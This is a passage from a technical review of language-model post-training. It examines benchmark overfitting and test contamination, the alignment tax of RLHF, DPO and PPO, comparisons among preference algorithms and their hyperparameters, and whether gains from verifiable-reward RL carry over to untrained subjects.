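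Mathematics shows a different pattern. Leaving the mathematical data out of SFT lowered MATH scores by 8 points and DeepMind Mathematics scores by 9, so what the model learned from that data carried over to DeepMind Mathematics. The later stages then raised MATH scores by 12.2 points at 8B and 9.3 at 70B, but DeepMind Mathematics scores by only 3.1 and 0.1.

Lambert and colleagues think the main reason is LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use for formulas. Many MATH problems require answers in LaTeX, while DeepMind Mathematics requires plain text, such as `x**2` for a square, and a final sentence in a set form. The trained models often wrote LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics too. This disrupted their reasoning and made the program that extracts answers fail, so the held-out score probably understates their mathematical ability. Choosing data and checkpoints by their MATH scores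 would favour models that write in the form MATH requires, even if nobody on the team preferred LaTeX.

### A lead that reverses

The comparison with Meta's models gives the clearest sign that Tülu 3 was tuned to the development suite. Tülu 3 beats Llama 3.1 Instruct by an average of 2.6 points on the twelve development scores at both sizes, but it loses on the seven held-out benchmarks, where it averages 34.2 against Llama's 36.4 at 8B and 47.2 against 51.3 at 70B. Safety, where Tülu 3 is much stronger, counts only in the development average, but Tülu 3 would still lead that average by 1 to 2 points without it.

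Meta may have used some of these held-out benchmarks to develop Llama, which would make the comparison unfair in Llama's favour. It can't have used IFEval-OOD or HREF, which were new, and Llama scored higher on both at both sizes. HREF might favour Llama because its usual judge and the baseline model it compares responses with are Llama 3.1 models, but a program scores IFEval-OOD. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage on developers' favoured benchmarks when they pooled results from many developers. In this case, though, a lead of two or three points on the suite a team tuned to is poor evidence that its model is better overall.

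### When the training split is as good as the test

RLVR papers often train on a benchmark's training split and report the score on its test split. The questions are different, so the test looks fair. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured what that separation is worth. They trained one copy of a model with GRPO on the training split and another on the test split itself, then compared both on the test split. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

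$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test-trained}} - P_{\text{train-trained}}}{P_{\text{test-trained}}},$$

where $P$ is pass@1 on the test split. A large gap would mean that seeing the test questions in advance is a real advantage. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training split | RL on test split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
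| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the test itself added at most 0.4 points. On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the training split produced 90% of the gain from training on the whole split.

A model that has already seen a question may still gain from learning how to present the answer. Gains over the original model therefore do not rule out the concern that Qwen had seen the questions in pretraining, although Chen and colleagues say they do. Their better evidence is that the gap stayed at or below about 1.1% for Llama-3-8B and in three subjects outside mathematics. They also contrast RL with SFT, reporting that a model trained on MATH's training split with worked reasoning scored 42.0 and one trained on the test split scored 64.2. Both SFT runs are a poor comparison because they lowered the model's score, which was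 68.8 before this training.

One interpretation of the small gap is that the model memorised few answers, because a reward of right or wrong carries little information about each question, and that what it learned from the training split worked just as well on new questions of the same kind. Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can no longer distinguish better generalisation from worse. These views are compatible, because separate splits protect against memorised answers, but the two splits are so alike that success on the test split is almost no evidence of success on any other kind of question. Tülu 3's RLVR gains on GSM8K and MATH have this limitation. On DeepMind Mathematics, the held-out mathematics benchmark, scores rose by 2.4 points at 8B and 0.4 at 70B during RLVR.

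Chen and colleagues propose reporting benchmark results by difficulty, including problems unlike the training data, and testing whether a model can reason from an unfamiliar rule. They tried all three, with mixed success.

To test the effect of problem difficulty, they trained five copies of the 7B model, each on one of five levels of mathematics problems. The copies' averages over all levels were within 1.5 points of each other. On the hardest level, the copy trained there scored 64.0 and the others averaged 54.9, but that copy had trained on the same problems. On a separate test with 40 problems per level, it solved 52.5% of the hardest ones, against 50.0% for the copy trained on the easiest level, a difference of one problem. Harder training problems clearly helped the 3B model, which averaged 78.5 on that test after training on the hardest level and 72.0 after training on the easiest.

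To measure performance on unfamiliar problems, they trained on 2,000 closely related questions and tested on five sets of 80, each less similar to the training questions than the last. The 7B model's gain shrank steadily, from 7.25 points on the most similar set to a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. The trend is more convincing than the loss, which amounts to two of the 80 problems.

The last test changed a rule of mathematics. One problem redefined the number of divisors so that 12 has five instead of six, and the model still answered six. The RL-trained 7B model solved 74.8% of ordinary problems and 41.2% of altered ones. Human checkers found about 5% of a sample of altered problems unsolvable, far too few to explain the drop. But Chen and colleagues give no scores for the model before RL, so the weakness may predate RL.

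### How long a benchmark stays held out

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) held out BigBench-Hard, MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics and the programming benchmark LBPP for the pretrained models, and ran none of them on Olmo 3 before release. BigBench-Hard had been a development benchmark for Tülu 3, and it is also in the suite for Olmo 3's post-trained models. That suite includes GPQA and AGIEval English too, which had been held out for Tülu 3. A benchmark is therefore held out only in relation to particular decisions, and developers have to specify those decisions.

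The post-training suite also pairs IFEval with IFBench, a newer test with different constraints. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, while Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 and 37.3. Reporting both scores makes overfitting to IFEval's constraints easier to spot. If developers start choosing checkpoints by IFBench as well, they will need another set of constraints to check for overfitting.

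For the models they trained by reinforcement learning directly from pretrained models, Ettinger and colleagues also removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning questions and the earlier training data. They cite evidence that when a model has already been trained on the evaluation questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its scores as much as rewards based on correctness, which would make any RLVR method look effective.

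Test data still leaked into the training data elsewhere in the project. The team reports results on ZebraLogic, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its test set in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The team has since corrected the data. Outsiders could find the error because the Allen Institute publishes its training data, but they can't run this check on models whose training data is private.

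## What preference training does to the other scores

The objective in preference training measures how much people or a reward model like an answer. It doesn't measure translation, arithmetic or general knowledge, so a model might lose some of these while it learns to give answers that people like. Researchers call such a loss the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

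$$F = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta),$$

where $C$ is a macro-average over benchmarks unrelated to the preference data, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it. A positive $F$ is a tax. Its size depends on which model counts as "before", and the early studies chose differently.

### The first measurements

OpenAI's researchers ran into the tax while training InstructGPT. As they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reinforcement learning left their models worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), at picking the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning, by adding a third term to the objective:

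$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The new term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding the term reduced the drops in score on all of these benchmarks and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Human judges liked the answers about as much as before, and they preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

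Raising the KL penalty worked less well. The reward fell considerably, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave similar results, so earlier damage from SFT probably wasn't the main cause. A more likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts. Over 96% of the training data was English, so the penalty probably did little to preserve the model's French.

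The researchers also doubted that these benchmarks matter much to users. About 18% of their customers' requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They still wanted any drop in benchmark scores to be small, because a large one would give developers a reason to use less aligned models.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They compared the mean accuracy of pretrained models and their RLHF versions on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models lost accuracy after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. Worked examples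 show a model what kind of answer to give, so RLHF may mainly have taught the larger models the same thing.

They found the same split by size on HumanEval, using models they had already fine-tuned on Python, although the preference data contained hardly any code. The 52B model improved modestly on every measure from pass@1 to pass@100, but the same model without RLHF did slightly better when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

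Bai and colleagues mention that the larger models may have had an advantage because 52B models wrote the answers in the preference data and because the multiple-choice format tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Size probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement with OpenAI, whose largest model had 175 billion parameters. The choice of benchmarks probably doesn't either, because both groups used HellaSwag.

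Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used a cleaner baseline, the SFT model from which RLHF began, and tracked benchmark scores during training. For each prompt they sampled several answers from a 3B model, fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, so an early checkpoint would have shown a gain on those benchmarks.

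The best remedy they found was to average the weights of the two models:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}.$$

They also tried early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. All of these recovered some ability but lost some reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the other methods. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when they used four times as much of that text as preference data. They suspect that this was still too little text to help, since it was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

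### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it needs much less compute than PPO, which raised the question of whether the two affect a model's abilities in the same way. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared them by training one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with each algorithm on the same five preference datasets. The resulting models were tested on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows PPO's lead over DPO in points.

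| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Mean of six categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

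In the other two categories, factual knowledge and instruction following, the average difference was only 0.1 points.

PPO has the higher mean on all five datasets, but some category averages depend on a single dataset. Its lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots. Most of its lead in reasoning comes from Nectar. Coding is the only category where PPO is ahead on every dataset.

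PPO raised truthfulness on average, but by 2.5 points less than DPO did. The SFT model scored 56.6, the PPO models averaged 59.9 and the DPO models averaged 62.4. In coding, the SFT model scored 45.1, and DPO lowered that score on three of the five datasets, by as much as 6.1 points. No PPO model scored below the SFT model in coding.

One possible reason is that PPO, unlike DPO, trains the model on its own latest answers. Ivison and colleagues also found that the PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the improvement in reasoning. Replacing the 13B reward model with a better 70B one had a similarly narrow benefit, raising the GSM8K score from 53 to 58 but the overall mean only from 62.2 to 62.8.

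The choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Training with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave overall means from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Eleven raised the mean, but seven lowered the coding score. The worst dataset, the 2024 set of Chatbot Arena votes, cut safety from 91.8 to 58.1 and coding from 45.1 to 37.7. Ivison and colleagues infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The best was a version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. It raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, and no category fell by more than 0.1. Factual knowledge stayed within a point of the SFT score with every dataset.

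### Eight algorithms at four sizes

By 2026 developers could choose among dozens of preference methods, but their inventors had tested most of them on different models and data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li compared many of them in one code base, using about 240 training runs that cost roughly $700 in computing time. The main comparison covers eight algorithms. All runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and trained only on GSM8K's training set. SFT trained the model to imitate the reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers.

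Three of the preference methods are related to DPO. IPO uses a squared loss to target a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO compares the answers' average log-probability per token. The last three algorithms, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO. In these "online" methods, the model writes new answers during training, here four per question.

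These are the scores on GSM8K's test problems when the answer had to be in the expected format:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
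| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5B parameters, Li tested five of the methods on both GSM8K and MATH. The best and worst are 19.3 points apart on GSM8K and 0.54 points apart on MATH. On the average of three general benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), the trained models differ by at most 0.47 points, and all are within 0.3 points of the starting checkpoint. At 7B, SimPO gained 10 points on GSM8K and lost 0.56 on the general benchmarks, the largest change of any method. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task used in training, and that training on mathematics neither helps nor harms general ability.

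The claim about harm is probably right for this kind of training, but the training was mild. A preference run on a 1.5B model lasted at most 27 minutes and used only school arithmetic, so it gives little idea of what a long run on general chat preferences would do. The three general benchmarks also miss some kinds of damage, because they compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed options and don't require it to write anything. Li did not test programming, instruction following or safety.

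The contrast between the 19.3-point spread on GSM8K and the 0.54-point spread on MATH is less informative than it looks. Without SimPO, the GSM8K spread falls to 8.9 points. MATH has 5,000 questions, so a score near 27% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the five MATH scores are statistically indistinguishable. Li tested only the trained models on MATH, which leaves open whether they all improved, all got worse or all stayed the same.

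### SimPO's rise from worst to best

SimPO is the worst of the preference methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model scale, noting that scores rose by 58 to 79 points between 3B and 7B. Most of that rise has nothing to do with post-training. The starting checkpoint itself rose by 65 points, partly because the 3B model so often put its answers in the wrong format. Comparing each method with its own starting checkpoint is more useful. In the runs that used LoRA at both sizes, DPO gained 5.3 points at 3B and 8.0 at 7B. SFT gained 7.4 at 3B and 0.6 at 7B, while SimPO lost 3.8 at 3B and gained 10.0 at 7B.

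The reversal still needs explaining, but the evidence for it is thin. All the 7B runs used LoRA, whereas Li trained every weight of the smaller models in the main comparison. Li compared the two methods at 3B and found hardly any difference, but SimPO scored exactly 6.90 with both, which is odd for such different procedures. Li didn't have enough hardware for full training at 7B. A bug also gave every supposed repeat the same data order, so each 7B score effectively comes from one run. SimPO led DPO by 2.0 points, about twice the standard error of a single score on this test.

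The lead also disappears under flexible matching, where DPO comes first. Li accepts that format explains part of the reversal, and format may explain most of the 7B gains. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* reports a GSM8K score of 88.4 for the same 7B model before any further training, which is higher than the score of any trained model here.

Li's SimPO settings were unusual too. SimPO's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

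where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in OpenAI's objective.) Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. To reach the margin, the average log-probability per token has to be $\gamma/\beta = 5$ higher for the preferred answer, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) gives the usual search range for $\beta$ as 2.5 to 10. At 2.5 the typical token has to be only 1.2 times as probable. SimPO's poor results at small sizes may therefore reflect this setting more than the method.

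### What online reinforcement learning added

SGRPO was the best method at 1.5B. It averaged 58.0 over three seeds (standard deviation 0.6), 3.6 points above SFT and 8.9 above DPO. At 0.5B it scored slightly lower than DPO and took 46 times as much computing time. Li attributes the lower score to the smaller model writing too few correct answers to learn from. If every question were equally hard, 42% of the 0.5B model's groups of four answers would contain no correct answer at the start of training, compared with 22% at 1.5B, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

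The results depended heavily on the details of the method. SGRPO, which applies its update token by token, scored 18 points higher at 1.5B than GSPO, which treats each answer as a unit. CISPO broke the model at both sizes. On MATH, SGRPO came fourth of the five methods. Li had no SGRPO runs at 3B or 7B, so the study can't show whether its lead on GSM8K would last in larger models.

### Twenty versions of DPO

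Li also trained DPO and 19 variants at 1.5B, with five seeds each, and tested them on GSM8K. None did significantly better than DPO after a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0026. SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The best variant was ORPO, which adds an SFT term to the preference loss. It scored 53.9 against DPO's 49.8, with a p-value of 0.013. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method gives the same significance results.

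The experiment is too small to support Li's conclusion that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and that the choice of loss changes scores by only about a point. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With that much variation and the corrected threshold, detecting a one-point effect would take about 150 runs per variant. Five runs can reliably detect only differences of 5.5 points or more. ORPO's 4.1-point lead has an ordinary 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.9, and a real gain is plausible because plain SFT also beat DPO at this size.

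For twelve of the methods, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss but different test scores. This is puzzling because the models always chose the most probable token. In a separate set of three runs with the seed bug fixed, DPO averaged 49.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.6. ORPO's lead over DPO would pass the corrected threshold if we used those runs for the comparison instead.

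Earlier work offers another reason not to rank losses by a single setting. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compares DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO over a grid of settings. At their best settings, the three scored almost the same, and SimPO beat DPO in 51% of head-to-head comparisons. SimPO and the length-normalised version did better than DPO when averaged over the grid. This suggests that the variants differ mainly in how easy it is to find a good setting.

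Some variants aim to fix the problem that DPO can make the preferred answer less probable. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. In a small DPO step, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

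$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l = \|g_w\|\,\big(\|g_w\| - \rho\,\|g_l\|\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The first term comes from pushing the preferred answer up and the second from pushing the rejected one down. If the two gradients point in similar directions, pushing one answer down drags the other with it. With $\rho = 0.8$ and a rejected-answer gradient 1.5 times as long as the other, the bracket is negative and the preferred answer becomes less probable.

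Chen and colleagues rescale the two gradients to prevent this. If lost probability were a major cause of lost ability, the correction should raise benchmark scores. On Qwen2.5-7B it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 44.8 to 45.3, well within the margin of error. On Mistral-7B the average rose from 24.3 to 36.4, but the low starting figure looks like a mistake. DPO's uncorrected scores on MMLU-Pro, BigBench-Hard and ARC match, to the hundredth, those of another method whose model had broken down and scored zero in mathematics. On the other three benchmarks, uncorrected DPO scored about as well as the methods that worked. A faulty evaluation or a copying error seems more likely than a real collapse on only those three benchmarks. Apart from the suspect Mistral result, these 7B results give little sign that lost probability affects benchmark scores after one epoch (one pass through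 the data).

### Learning rate, β and the number of epochs

Longer training does more visible damage. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models for five epochs with DPO at three values of $\beta$. They measured average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate compares each model with its own starting checkpoint, so a value below 50% means the judges preferred the starting checkpoint. The next table shows the DPO checkpoint that had the highest benchmark average and the one that had the highest win rate.

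| Model | Highest benchmark average | Win rate there | Highest win rate | Benchmark average there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.1 | 6.2 | 16.3 | 32.8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6 | 57.1 | 71.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 57.4 |

Choosing the 8B checkpoint by win rate would raise win rate by half a point but lower average accuracy by 1.8 points. At 1B, average accuracy would fall by 3.9 points. A benchmark average can also fail to reflect damage to conversation. DPO made the smallest model's conversation so bad that it won only 6 to 16% of comparisons. The same model trained with Najafi and Fyshe's own method won 62%, though its benchmark average was only 1.4 points higher.

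With $\beta = 0.01$, the lowest value tested, the 360M model's win rate fell from 71.8% after one epoch to 53.2% after five. The 1B model's fell from about 45% to 12%. This isn't surprising, because a low $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference. The more worrying result for developers is that their usual validation measure, how often the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one, was highest with $\beta = 0.01$ at every size. A developer choosing settings by that measure alone would have picked the value at which the 1B model's win rate collapsed.

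SimPO did worse than DPO in all of these experiments, and its win rate with the smallest model fell from about 37% to between 5 and 20%. But the $\beta$ values were again far below the usual range, so this is weak evidence that SimPO is generally more damaging than DPO.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, interacts with $\beta$. At the start of DPO training, the gradient for a pair is

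$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(g_w - g_l),$$

so with plain gradient descent the first step is proportional to $\beta$ times the learning rate. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) makes use of this by pairing a $\beta$ of 0.001 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 0.01 with $10^{-7}$ and 0.1 with $10^{-8}$. On MATH-500 the higher values of $\beta$ ran into a lower ceiling, and the researchers describe a trade-off between performance and stability. A learning rate that is safe with one $\beta$ may not be safe with another.

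Recommended settings don't always work on a new task. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025), the learning rate that ORPO's inventors recommend, $8\times10^{-6}$, significantly lowered mathematics scores, even though the researchers were training for mathematics. Their best ORPO model used a rate 16 times lower and scored 79.0 on GSM8K and 50.8 on MATH. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes using a still lower rate for DPO, $5\times10^{-8}$, and taking the final checkpoint from just before the loss levels off to avoid overtraining.

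### When preference training costs ability

What the preferences reward and how far training moves the model seem to affect whether it loses ability more than the choice of preference algorithm does. Training on votes that favour toxic answers made Tülu 2 less safe under both DPO and PPO. Long runs at a low $\beta$ damaged even conversation, which they were meant to improve. A short run on broad, carefully rated preferences usually leaves factual knowledge unchanged and makes the model more truthful and better at following instructions. SFT may be the riskier stage, since *CapTrack* (2026) found substantially less forgetting after DPO than after instruction fine-tuning in a matched comparison.

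Coding and safety scores can fall even when a recipe works well overall, as happened in the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B. PPO preserved coding scores better than DPO in the one direct comparison, but that used a single 13B model with one run per dataset. A developer who can't run PPO can still stop training early, average the weights with the starting checkpoint, or choose different data. They can also test code and open-ended answers after every epoch.

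Most of this evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that conclusions from small models could be wrong for larger ones, because in their experiments the same training that hurt small models helped big ones. If that still holds, the losses measured since then overstate the harm preference training does to the largest models. None of the later comparisons included a model large enough to test this.

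## Whether gains from verifiable rewards reach untrained subjects

Verifiers work best in mathematics and programming, so developers do most of their RLVR there, but users ask about many other things. Two studies tested whether the gains carry over to other subjects, with seemingly conflicting results. Huan and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved at other tasks. Hu and colleagues found that RLVR mostly improves performance on subjects close to those used in training and can reduce it on others.

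### One set of mathematics problems, two training methods

Huan and colleagues first audited more than 20 open models using the Transferability Index, the relative gain on other tasks divided by the relative gain in mathematics. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the comparison had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one.

However, the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which had conversational skills to lose, while all the RL models began as pretrained ones. On the four non-reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averages 31.8 as a pretrained model and 56.8 after its developers' instruction tuning. OpenThinker3-7B, an SFT model built on the instruction-tuned version, averages 19.4. This is below even the pretrained model's score, so the different starting points can't explain the whole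 loss.

Models with very different results can also have nearly the same index. DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, has an index of −6.8, and LIMO-32B, an SFT model, has −6.7, but the RL model's non-reasoning average fell by 14.4 points and the SFT model's by only 3.3. Part of the larger fall may be a measurement error, because the pretrained Qwen model's IFEval score of 83.8 is suspiciously high. Without IFEval, the RL model still lost 11.2 points. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities.

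For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with SFT and with RL on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger Qwen model and kept those with correct answers, making one set with long "thinking" passages and one without. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Training with each method took about one and a half passes through the problems.

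| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| SFT with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |

(The table corrects two of the printed averages for other reasoning.)

RL did best in every group. SFT with thinking came close in mathematics, but its non-reasoning average fell by more than half. Both SFT models also got worse at programming. Their LiveCodeBench scores fell from 29.7 to 21.9 and 23.5, while RL raised the score to 40.6.

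Some of the SFT loss probably comes from how the models answer. On HaluEval, which tests for invented facts, guessing should get about half the questions right, but the SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3, so they must usually have failed to answer in a form the scorer could read. Such effects can be large. With the same weights, Qwen3-14B, the developers' own post-trained version of the same pretrained model, averages 70.1 on non-reasoning tasks with thinking turned off and 29.3 with it on.

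The decline still matters to users. When Huan and colleagues asked an SFT model for a resignation email, it wrote thousands of repetitive tokens about the instructions, while the RL model wrote the email. Without HaluEval, the SFT models' averages still fell by 21.6 and 11.4 points.

The experiment used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, so SFT with a lower learning rate might have done less damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also questions the common view that SFT memorises while RL generalises, and analyses how the result depends on optimisation, data and the model's capability.

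A second pair of models supports the main result. Other researchers had trained Qwen3-14B-Base by RL on questions from several subjects, and Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on worked answers to questions from that dataset. The non-reasoning average was 45.9 after RL, almost unchanged, and 23.3 after SFT. Some individual scores changed much more than the average under RL. The score for common sense about time fell by 16.5 points, while the HaluEval score rose by 20.

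In the 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues name on-policy training, where a model learns from its own answers instead of a teacher's, as the main cause of transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. If they are right, the results are evidence about on-policy training more than about RL itself.

### Eighteen models against their starting checkpoints

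Hu and colleagues instead tested whether RLVR models beat the models they were built from. They evaluated 18 open models, most of them trained on mathematics, code or both. Of the 16 benchmarks they used, four cover mathematics, seven cover code, and five cover what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

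These averages are uncertain. The changes outside the trained subjects range from −27.9 to +24.3 points. If we treat the 18 models as a sample, the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −10 to +3 points. The interval for the trained subjects also includes zero.

At least two of the starting scores are also implausible. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder scores 67.3% with 3 billion parameters but only 0.5% with 7 billion and 5.0% with 14 billion. The larger models probably produced answers that the scorer couldn't use. The RLVR models built on them show gains of 30 and 25 points in code. Without these two models, the average change in trained subjects drops from +2.87 to −0.2, and the average change in other subjects becomes −3.7.

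The five models that started from the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, allow a cleaner comparison. On average, they gained 3.3 points in their trained subjects and lost 0.3 in other subjects.

Hu and colleagues also report that models trained on knowledge-intensive material gained 21.4 points in mathematics, but their own scores don't support this. Both finance models got worse at mathematics, by 3.5 and 10.6 points in the pooled average. The large gain comes from an Nvidia model listed as trained for instruction following, whose AIME score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. Other training between the two checkpoints is a more likely cause of that rise.

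### Three subjects, one starting checkpoint

The 18 models differ in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO three times, each time on 40,000 questions from a single domain. The next table gives the change in points, counting each benchmark equally. The last column leaves out FinBench, a set of financial problems.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Knowledge without FinBench |
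| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |

Mathematics training raised six of the seven code scores. Code training didn't carry over to mathematics, and it lowered GSM8K by 4.7 points. Its effects on code were mixed, with BigCodeBench rising by 14.1 points and HumanEval falling by 12.2.

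Training on knowledge questions lowered the knowledge average, even though the reward during training rose by 71%. The model was learning something, but it didn't help with these five benchmarks. Hu and colleagues describe the model's gain in mathematics as statistically significant, but it is only 1.4 points in the pooled average, and elsewhere in their paper a gain of 2.07 points on the same benchmarks is not significant.

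FinBench fell in all three runs, by 4.8 to 10.6 points. Without it, neither mathematics nor code training visibly lowered the knowledge average. FinBench also seems to be the main reason Hu and colleagues report a loss for the mathematics run. Their pooled average outside mathematics fell by 1.81 points, but the average rises by 0.5 points if the 12 benchmarks are weighted equally.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the reasoning is across domains. They had one language model solve a sample of tasks and another label each step with a category such as planning, setting up or calculating. They measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. The small difference between mathematics and code fits the transfer from mathematics to code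 but doesn't explain why code training failed to help mathematics.

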